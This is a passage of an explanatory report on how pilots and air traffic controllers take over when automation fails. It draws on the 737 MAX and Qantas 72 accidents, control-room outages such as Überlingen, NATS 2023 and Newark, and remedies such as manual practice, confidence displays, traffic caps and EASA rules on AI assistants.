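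### How one sensor moved the 737 MAX's tail

The automation stopped flying the aircraft on Air France 447, but on the Boeing 737 MAX it kept moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while the pilots were flying by hand. The stabiliser tilts to push the nose up or down. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by setting this tilt so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

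The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by trimming the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, issued in September 2019, sets out how the original version worked. With a faulty sensor, it produced a loop:

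1. One angle-of-attack sensor gives a reading that is far too high.
2. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, the reading activates MCAS.
3. MCAS trims the nose down for about ten seconds.
4. The pilots trim it back up with switches on their control wheels.
5. The sensor still reads high, so MCAS trims the nose down again five seconds after the pilots stop.

The pilots therefore have to reverse every MCAS movement completely. If they undo only 90% of each one, after ten movements the stabiliser is out of position by one full movement.

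They can end the loop with two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. But first they have to recognise that the trim is the problem. The false reading also made the captain's speed and altitude disagree with the first officer's and activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Unlike the stall warning that the Air France crew did not respond to, this one was false, and the MAX crews had to fly despite it.

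### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. Two different crews then flew the aircraft:

| | Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October | Departure from Jakarta, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker | Active throughout the flight | Active for most of the flight |
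| Response to the trim | Crew countered it, then saw that the aircraft was trimming itself | Crew countered it more than 20 times in six minutes |
| Checklists | Unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and runaway stabiliser | Started the one for airspeed disagreement |
| Electric trim | Captain disconnected it | Crew left it connected |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 on board |

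The first captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost immediately. From this simple experiment, he could tell which system to disconnect but not why it was misbehaving. He disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The second crew had a similar clue when they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate during that time, and the automatic trim movements resumed after the crew retracted the flaps. But neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS, so they had little reason to connect the trim with the flaps. They also had to deal with repeated radio calls from air traffic control.

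The first crew could have made the next takeover easier with a fuller report. After landing, they reported the speed and altitude alerts, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore had to find for themselves the solution that the first crew had used the previous evening.

Both crews controlled the aircraft by hand while the fault was active. The main difference was that the first crew identified the trim system as the problem. Two flights are too few to tell whether that came from better training, better teamwork or luck.

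### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and telling pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of failure shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right.

The crew discussed the switches and apparently moved them to cutout. However, they had not first trimmed the aircraft all the way back, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two short electric trim movements, which suggests the motor had been reconnected. MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

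This crew had evidently diagnosed the problem correctly and disconnected the right system, but too soon. Switching off the trim motor stopped MCAS, but it also removed the quickest way to undo what MCAS had already done.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser movement, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. A three-second response would interrupt a ten-second movement less than a third of the way through.

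Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered the movement, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude alerts to distract them. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

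The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might set off. It also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB statement that the recommendations did not analyse what the accident pilots did. The recommendations are therefore strong evidence that the design process was flawed, but they do not show that the pilots' skills were sound.

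To address the loop, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it can no longer operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019). The Lion Air sensors differed by about 20 degrees, so the redesigned system would not have activated on either flight.

### Qantas 72: recovering without a diagnosis

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth. One of the three units that supplied its systems with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other data began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false.

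Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft descended 650 feet before the crew returned it to its cruising height. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the aircraft pitched down again and descended about 400 feet. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

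The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the pitch-downs to the way the computers filtered angle-of-attack data. Normally the computers averaged the values from the first two units. If either value differed greatly from those of the other two units, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real.

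The crew could not have known this, and the faulty unit gave no relevant fault message for its false speed and angle-of-attack data. But they recognised that the aircraft might pitch down again. Because of that risk and the serious injuries, they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

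The crew carried out the third step well and sensibly decided to land without completing the fourth. But the fault was easier to recover from than those on the MAX, because the pitch-down commands ended by themselves, the aircraft was high above the sea, and the other two data units kept working normally. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that this design flaw could have caused anything worse. Qantas 72 is good evidence that pilots can manage a fault they do not understand, but not that this crew would have saved one of the MAX flights.

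### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies, but they usually know which one is coming. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams used a realistic Boeing 747 simulator to test whether this practice prepares pilots for unexpected emergencies. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the experiment as a response to accidents in which crews had not applied what they learned in training.

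Pilots in the study faced emergencies, such as a stall, both as they knew them from training and unexpectedly. They responded appropriately and consistently when the emergency matched their training, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. A good result in a predictable test may therefore show that a pilot can perform a manoeuvre, but not that the pilot will recognise when to use it.

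A later simulator experiment in the Netherlands tested varied, unpredictable practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them had little recent reason to know well. Ten practised the failures in mixed order, with varying details, and were not told which would come next. The other ten knew what would fail and repeated the same failures in blocks.

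All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of faults. One engine lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. To land safely, they had to realise that the uneven thrust would overpower the controls if they flew too slowly with too much power. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when the controls stopped responding, which made the problem worse.

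The two groups had performed about equally in a test of manual control, so the difference probably came from how well they understood the fault. The unpredictable group also found the events less surprising and easier to understand. But the benefit was limited to the kind of fault they had practised. In a test with a false airspeed reading, the groups did not differ significantly. Pilots who identified that fault took about two minutes on average.

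The experiment was small, and it does not show how long the benefit lasts because the surprise test came soon after the practice. None of the pilots was in real danger, and they rated themselves as more surprised than startled. Surprise is the discovery that events do not match expectations, while startle is a rapid reaction to something sudden and intense.

### Lost skill or poor design?

BEA's evidence on Air France 447 supports a narrower claim than the one people often make, that the accident proves automation has eroded manual flying. Air France had not trained either copilot to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flew, so they may have had little such skill to lose. BEA did warn that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills. An internal Air France safety review had also found that some long-haul pilots, and some who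 had come straight from flight school, flew poorly.

The flying pilot had made one landing in the previous 30 days, and the monitoring pilot had made two. Simulator tests have linked infrequent landings to less precise flying, but landing practice would not have taught these pilots how little to move the controls at 35,000 feet.

Better handling would probably have saved Air France 447, because steady control would have given the crew time to diagnose the fault. Better equipment might also have saved it. Air France had begun replacing the probes with a newer model, and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. A clear message about the airspeed could have led the crew to the right procedure.

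The case against the design is much stronger for the MAX. More practice at ordinary hand flying would not have taught the Lion Air crew about MCAS, and they had already countered its movements more than 20 times. Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Their criticism of training concerns a situation the pilots had never been prepared for, rather than a skill that had faded.

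Design and skill also depend on each other. By assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, Boeing made their skill part of the aircraft's protection against a faulty sensor. BEA described a similar weakness after the Air France 447 accident. The design's safety depended on pilots first controlling the aircraft and then finding the right procedure. The crew failed to control the aircraft, which made finding the procedure nearly impossible.

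Accident reports cannot show how often pilots take over successfully. BEA found that crews' accounts of earlier airspeed failures were often imprecise and that investigators frequently had no cockpit voice recording from those flights. Successful takeovers, which would show what most pilots can do, therefore left much less evidence than the accident that killed 228 people.

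## Keeping aircraft apart when control rooms lose their systems

When a control room's systems fail, the aircraft are usually unaffected and their pilots can keep flying, but controllers still have to keep them apart with whatever equipment is left. Controllers call this working in a degraded mode.

### What controllers can still do

Losing an advisory tool or a conflict detector does the least damage. The controller can still see the aircraft and speak to their pilots, so she can find and resolve conflicts herself if she has kept the skill and the sector is not too full.

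Controllers use flight data to know where each aircraft is going. Without the data, they may see on radar that an aircraft is approaching a junction of two routes but not know which one it will take. They can ask the pilot, or the colleague who is sending them the aircraft, but that takes time on a busy frequency. Handovers also become slower. In September 2025, a fault in the automation between two control facilities at Denver forced controllers to hand flights over manually, and the FAA slowed arrivals, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom*.

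If the radar fails, overlapping radar sites may allow a controller at another facility to step in, as ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* explains. Otherwise the controller has to work without radar, which requires wider spacing between aircraft, so a sector that was comfortably full may suddenly have far too many.

A controller who loses radio contact can see a conflict coming but cannot warn the pilots. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists the fallbacks: backup and emergency frequencies, text messages to the cockpit, satellite links and coloured lights from the tower. If pilots hear nothing, they first continue along the last path the controller gave them. If the silence lasts, they broadcast their position to other aircraft and follow their flight plan. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system,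 still works because it does not depend on the control room.

When radar and radio fail together, pilots depend on the instructions they already have. NATS's training college requires controllers to ensure separation, and this matters most during such a failure. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six miles in 90 seconds. If its last instruction was safe only with a follow-up, it could close the whole gap to another aircraft in that time.

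### Why unreliable data can be worse than none

A controller knows at once to change her method when her radar screen goes blank, but not when it freezes. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each covering 8 miles a minute, and the screen freezes for 30 seconds without warning. At the end of the 30 seconds, it still shows them 12 miles apart when they are really 4 miles apart, which is less than the 5-mile minimum.

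Intermittent radar data cause a different problem. Each time the radar picture returns, the controller has to decide whether to trust it, and she may switch repeatedly between radar and pilots' reports. A backup system that starts only when the main one fails completely may also stay idle while the main one cuts in and out.

Incomplete data are still useful if the controller can tell which parts are sound. Even one working radar feed and one clear frequency are much better than nothing. The danger comes from having good and bad data on the same screen with nothing to distinguish them.

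### When a sector is too full for one person

An assistant that does part of a controller's work may let an air traffic service put more aircraft in her sector, which is one of the main reasons to buy one. But if the assistant fails, the sector may hold more aircraft than she can handle without it, and the aircraft cannot stop and wait.

Suppose a sector holds 18 evenly spaced aircraft, each of which takes 12 minutes to cross it, and the controller can handle 12 without the assistant. These figures are invented, and a real limit would vary with the airspace, the weather and the person. Normally, 1.5 aircraft enter and leave the sector each minute. If entries stop, the sector is down to 12 aircraft after four minutes, or after eight if entries are only halved.

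In general, let *N* be the number of aircraft in the sector, *T* the time each takes to cross, *U* the unaided limit and *r* the share of normal entries that continues. The sector has *N* − *U* aircraft too many, and the number falls by (1 − *r*) × *N*/*T* each minute. Dividing one by the other gives

**time to reach the limit = *T* × (1 − *U*/*N*) / (1 − *r*).**

This works only if *r* is no greater than *U*/*N*. Above that, the number of aircraft settles at *r* × *N* and never reaches the limit:

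| Entries | Fall per minute at first | Time until 12 aircraft remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 4 minutes |
| Cut by half | 0.75 | 8 minutes |
| Cut by a third | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Cut by a quarter | 0.375 | Never: the sector settles at 13 or 14 |

A modest restriction may therefore do too little however long it lasts. Delay and manual skill also matter. If the controller and her colleagues need three minutes to arrange a complete stop, the four minutes become seven. If her skills have faded and her real limit is 10, a complete stop takes more than five minutes to bring traffic down to that limit, and halving entries takes almost 11 minutes.

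A service could instead limit the traffic while the assistant is working. The sector could start with no more than 14 aircraft if it had to be back at 12 within two minutes of a complete stop. That limit would give up four of the six extra aircraft the assistant made possible.

The calculation also assumes that neighbouring sectors accept the aircraft that leave. If those sectors have lost the same tool, their controllers will also want to stop aircraft from entering. Some aircraft would then have to circle in the original sector, and the number there would fall more slowly or not at all.

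### Überlingen, 2002

The four failures that follow all involved conventional systems rather than AI assistants. The controllers had been managing the traffic themselves until the failure, so they started with a knowledge of it that someone supervising an AI agent might lack.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Swiss control centre in Zurich was handling both flights while technicians worked on its systems. The controller still had radar, but not the visual warning that normally flagged a developing conflict. The main telephone system was also off, and its backup was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

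The Zurich controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated at night. He was busy with a late arrival at another airport and did not notice the conflict in time. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's followed the controller.

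TCAS had coordinated its commands to the two aircraft, which would very probably have missed each other if both crews had followed them. But it did not show those commands to the controller, who repeated his own conflicting instruction. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

Restricting traffic would have done little at Überlingen, because few aircraft were in the area. The controller was short of attention, which a limit on the number of aircraft does not measure. The accident also did not show that he lacked the skill to separate two aircraft, which is simple for a controller who sees the problem early. Any one of the conflict display, the telephone and the second controller could have made up for the absence of the other two, but maintenance and a staffing habit had removed all three that night.

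### The UK flight-planning failure, 2023

On 28 August 2023, the UK lost the automatic processing of its flight plans, but radar and radio kept working. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it confused Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which share the code DVL. As a result, it placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

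The software shut itself down to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and also shut down. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran identical software. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds. The software had previously handled more than 15 million flight plans without this problem.

The automatic system typically processed 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had only seven terminals, because they normally entered just the few plans that the software rejected. Each terminal handled a plan about every seven minutes, so keeping up with the usual traffic would have taken nearly 90 terminals.

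Controllers did not lose their flight data immediately, because their system held four hours' worth in advance. But those data grew less accurate as aircraft changed their speeds, routes and heights. Staff therefore spent most of their manual capacity on updating flights already in the air, and NATS and Eurocontrol cut the traffic:

| Time restriction took effect | Flights allowed into UK airspace per hour |
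|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

These limits could not hold back aircraft already in the air or coming from beyond Europe and its neighbouring regions. NATS began easing them at 15:24 and lifted the last at 18:03. The review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

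The failure mainly tested the ability of NATS's engineers to diagnose a fault, and put little strain on controllers' ability to separate aircraft. The specialist on call took an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that could not be done remotely, and the engineers did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes, because its staff understood how two connected systems exchanged data. NATS's engineers knew each system well but did not understand this exchange.

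NATS told the review that about 200 extra staff could do 80% of the software's work by hand during the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Even if they prevented the entire cost of such a failure, they would pay for themselves only if one happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that much typing to introduce more errors. The review accepted that a manual reserve that large was not justified, but wanted NATS to look for smaller improvements. Cutting traffic was a reasonable fallback here because the stored data gave everyone time to do it.

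### Newark, 2024 and 2025

Controllers at Newark had no such warning. In July 2024, the FAA moved control of the airport's approach traffic from New York to Philadelphia, but the radar data still came through the New York facility. In *Newark Airport systems outage was 'most dangerous situation,' air traffic controller says*, Muntean, Marsh and colleagues quote a controller who said the link had already failed at least twice before April 2025. During one of those failures, controllers could not reach the crew of a FedEx cargo aircraft, which overshot the final approach path and entered the busy airspace over LaGuardia.

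That incident shows the limits of telling pilots to continue as instructed. An aircraft approaching the final path at an angle normally needs a further clearance to turn onto it. If the radio is silent, an aircraft that stays on its last heading can fly straight across the path.

On 28 April 2025, the Philadelphia controllers lost both radar and radio for up to 90 seconds while handling about 15 to 20 flights. The main line had failed and the backup did not take over immediately. Pilots called for instructions and heard nothing. When the radio returned, the radar was still out, and one controller told a pilot to "just stay on the arrival and maintain 6,000", according to AviationPros' *Newark Controllers Fear for Safety at Airport* (2025). The instruction was sensible without radar because an aircraft on a published route at a fixed altitude follows a predictable path. Newark's tower also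 stopped departures.

The same thing happened on 9 May. In a recording, a controller tells a FedEx crew that the screens have gone black again and passes the flight to another frequency. Two days later the main line failed again, but this time the backup worked and the radar stayed on. The controllers' skills can hardly have changed in two days, so the comparison is good evidence of how much a working backup helps.

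People disagreed about how dangerous the outages were. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told ABC News that the risk of a collision had risen, but not significantly, because aviation has many other safeguards. A controller on duty that April day called it the most dangerous situation possible. Guzzetti may be right about the average risk, but the danger to a particular flight depended on the last instruction its pilots had received and on what lay ahead of it. Nobody was hurt, but the outages were few and brief, so that is weak evidence either way.

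The controllers had good reason to distrust their equipment, and one told AviationPros that they had "no faith" in it. But calibrated trust helps only when there is an alternative, and the controllers had no second radar picture to compare with the first.

The outage also left fewer staff to manage traffic if the systems failed again. According to Muntean and colleagues, a supervisor, three controllers and a trainee took 45 days of trauma leave. The FAA later limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour, down about 27% from 38 or 39 of each. The limit reflected the staff shortage and the state of the equipment, and one of the airport's two main runways was closed for construction that spring, so the cut does not measure how many aircraft the controllers could handle without radar.

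### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

In November 2026, controllers across the United States had to deal with intermittent data. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, an Associated Press article, reports the explanation FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. A technician was installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas, unaware that its intended fibre line had a fault. When he forced the installation through, a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line across the FAA's network and overwhelmed the older routers that carried radar and radio signals.

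Controllers at 17 of the 22 en-route centres reported intermittent radar and radio, at times on both their primary and backup lines. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The analysis was still preliminary in early December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The equipment that failed was separate from SMART, the AI planning tool that the FAA had extended to all 22 centres three days earlier.

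The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA announced a nationwide halt to departures at 3:54 p.m., as The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026) reports, and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, attributed the shutdown to inconsistent data, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop*. He said controllers never completely lost radar or communications.

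About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when departures stopped, and controllers had to bring them down with the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), Nick Daniels, a controller for 27 years, said that when a frequency becomes intermittent, controllers look for a nearby colleague whose frequency still reaches the aircraft and move the pilot to it. He thought controllers across the country had probably been doing this. It requires knowledge of the neighbouring sectors and cooperation between colleagues, and a test of how well one person projects two flight paths measures neither.

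Unstable radar makes such transfers harder. A controller normally checks that an aircraft is on the next controller's screen before telling the pilot to change frequency, an industry representative explained in the Associated Press' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (2026). If that screen is unreliable, the two controllers have to agree by voice which aircraft they are talking about and where it is.

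Stopping departures also helped some sectors much sooner than others. A sector next to a busy airport loses part of its incoming traffic within minutes. A sector an hour's flight from the airports that feed it keeps receiving aircraft at nearly the normal rate for most of that hour, unless controllers slow, hold or divert them on the way. At least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Traffic Control Outage Explained*, and fewer than 400 aircraft were still airborne when Duffy gave an update that evening. If an assistant had let the distant sectors take more aircraft than their controllers could handle unaided, the ground stop would have come too late to help those sectors.

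Controllers and pilots evidently coped well, but the public accounts come mainly from people with something at stake. Duffy was asking for $50 billion to modernise the air traffic control system, and Daniels leads the controllers' union. The aircraft also may have come too close to each other before landing safely. Investigators could check by comparing the surviving radar recordings with the positions the aircraft recorded, and counting how often two aircraft came closer than the minimum separation.

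## Practice, design and rules that keep the fallback working

Recordings can show how controllers coped with the November 2026 outage, but outages are too rare to serve as training. Airlines and air traffic services therefore have to arrange practice, choose assistants that keep their users attentive, or limit how much work people must take over when a system fails. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and most of it concerns conventional automation.

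### Hand flying on ordinary flights

The simplest way to preserve handling skills is to switch the autopilot off more often. In January 2013, after flight data had shown an increase in handling errors, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low and to write this into their policies.

The practice costs little because the flight is taking place anyway. Disconnecting the autopilot 12 minutes before landing instead of three would raise the long-haul first officer's practice from seven minutes a month to 29. But the other pilot has more to monitor, and any mistake happens with passengers on board. Airlines therefore prefer pilots to practice in quiet airspace and good weather, which least resemble the conditions of a failure.

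Pilots can't practise some skills on ordinary flights. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft may cruise with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, the rules generally call for automatic altitude control. Crews therefore can't routinely practise hand flying at 35,000 feet, a skill in which the copilots of Air France 447 had never trained.

Hand flying also does little for cognitive skills if the pilot just follows the flight director. Pilots could practise these skills with the autopilot on, for example by working out when to start the descent before checking the flight management system's calculation. This would take a minute and add almost no risk, and the 747 simulator results suggest that pilots most need practice in thinking ahead of the aircraft.

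In January 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised how the FAA had followed up its own advice. The FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and it did not ensure that airlines emphasised manual flying enough in training. The inspector general asked for standards to determine whether pilots had enough opportunity to develop, maintain and demonstrate the skill. The FAA issued another alert in 2017 and an advisory circular on managing the flight path in 2022, but neither is binding. An airline could use flight recorders, which log when the autopilot is on, to find out how much its pilots fly by hand. Pilots would have to agree to this because airlines usually keep the data anonymous.

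### Unannounced failures in the simulator

A simulator can reproduce the dangerous cases. The best evidence for making them unpredictable comes from the Dutch experiment with engine and rudder failures, which needed only about half an hour of practice. Giving each two-person crew an extra half-hour twice a year would take an airline with 1,000 pilots 500 simulator hours, or three weeks' continuous use of one simulator.

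Since March 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to give pilots some of this training in simulators, covering stalls, upsets, unreliable airspeed, and departures and arrivals flown by hand. But a pilot who knows in advance that a session includes false airspeed readings doesn't have to diagnose them. Airlines could make the exercises less predictable by varying their order and details, without adding simulator time.

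Variety matters because the benefit in the Dutch experiment did not carry over to a different kind of fault. It matters for controllers too. If the assistant shuts down with a clear message in every exercise, controllers practise only for failures they are told about. Other exercises would need a frozen radar picture, a radio that cuts in and out, or a conflict list that stays empty while two aircraft converge.

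### Practising with wrong advice

People can learn that an assistant makes mistakes by reading about them or by experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the second method on 24 people running a simulated process plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Some participants received a few wrong diagnoses in training, and the others received none.

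The researchers recorded which readings participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with those needed to verify it. The 1993 complacency experiment had no such standard. Participants generally checked too little, but those who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked significantly more than the others. When the aid later gave false advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

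Training with errors therefore reduced complacency without removing it. It adds little work, because an instructor only has to insert a few bad advisories into exercises that trainees would do anyway. But trainees may learn the wrong error rate. If 20% of the advice is wrong in training but only 1% in service, a controller who believes the training figure will check about four and a half times as often as they should under the sampling formula. Instructors can reduce this problem by telling trainees the true rate and choosing errors that show where the tool is weak, such as slow climbs or traffic near storms.

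### Ten minutes without the assistant

Another remedy is to return the task to the person briefly during normal work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants flew a simple simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice any engine faults it missed.

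All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The comparison groups never took over the task. After the automation resumed, the two groups that took over detected significantly more failures than they had before.

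The second group's result is useful because a service could save money by returning work only to people whose monitoring has slipped. But ten minutes of manual work is still 11% of a 90-minute session, and the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes afterwards. It showed that a spell of manual work revives attention, but did not test whether such spells preserve a skill over years. Preserving a skill would probably require harder tasks and feedback on how well people did them.

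The assistant also has to return flights to the controller at a safe time. If it gives her ten flights when she is busy, it creates the emergency that the return is meant to prepare her for. When traffic is quiet, an air traffic service could hand back a few flights while a colleague watches, and let the controller keep them until they leave the sector.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), by Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, describes the tower assistant in HAIKU, a European research project. The assistant carries out repetitive tasks at a remotely controlled airport, while the controller watches and steps in when something unusual happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. This division relieves the controller of routine work but leaves her to handle the hardest cases with the least practice. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, criticises this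 approach as a "left over" design in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026).

### Showing when the tool is unsure

Showing users how confident an aid is helps them decide which advice to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight.

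Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more willing to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This study is some of the most relevant evidence for AI assistants because it involved pilots, a learned system and advice that was sometimes wrong. It also measured what happened to the aircraft, whereas most experiments on explanations measured whether people accepted the advice.

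The benefit depends on the confidence figure being right. Suppose the hypothetical storm tool gives 1,000 advisories, 50 of them wrong, and marks 90 as uncertain, including 45 of the wrong ones. A controller who checks only those 90, and makes no mistakes, catches 90% of the errors while reviewing 9% of the advisories. But the tool shows full confidence in the other five wrong advisories, so she is less likely to question them than she would be without the display. If traffic comes to differ from the training data, such errors may become more common without any visible change in the display.

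Kirwan argues that theoretical training alone, however extensive, would not let pilots follow a machine-learning system's reasoning; the system must also provide explanations. A display of the system's confidence is easier to use, because a pilot can act on "uncertain" without knowing how the system arrived at it.

### Limiting traffic to what people can handle

All these remedies try to keep people capable. An air traffic service can also cap traffic at what its controllers can handle without the assistant, so that a failure never leaves them with more than they can manage. This is the only remedy that protects a controller whose skills have already faded, but the service gives up some of the extra flights that the assistant was bought to allow.

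Manual practice affects how high the cap can be set. In the invented sector with 12-minute crossings, the cap was 14 aircraft for a controller who could handle 12 alone. If her limit falls to 10, the cap has to fall to 12, and the sector can take 60 flights an hour instead of 70. Regular practice that prevents this decline would preserve capacity for ten flights an hour, which gives managers a commercial reason to pay for it.

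The service would have to test controllers regularly without the assistant and base the cap on the weaker results, since the assistant may fail on anyone's shift.

### Binding rules and proposals in Europe

Most of what aviation authorities have written about AI assistants is not yet binding. The main law in Europe is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, termed automation bias in the Act.

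Those requirements reach aviation indirectly. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take account of them, and EASA is drafting those rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. This first proposal is a general framework for assistance and human-AI teaming, according to Unmanned Airspace, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply it to each part of aviation. Under EASA's terms for the task, the work may change the regulations on licensing aircrew and controllers, among others, so new rules could eventually affect what people must practise as well as how companies build the software.

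EASA's concept papers are guidance, but they can become binding for a single product through "special conditions", which are extra requirements for a design with features that existing rules do not cover. The agency was already using the first two papers this way in certification projects, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023).

The proposed third paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent. In these operations, a designer cannot simply name a human as the fallback, because a remote supervisor may never have flown the aircraft by hand and may lack the instruments or time to start.

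On how people take over, EASA asks for "a clear and workable human role", including training, alerting, override and recovery. In its September 2026 summary for aviation authorities, EASA warned that putting a person in the loop is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. That is the right question to ask when someone must take over a sector that an assistant has been running for 40 minutes. According to slides that ICAO published, EASA includes de-skilling among the ethical issues applicants must assess, along with privacy and unfair bias. The slides also list a provision on adapting training to AI.

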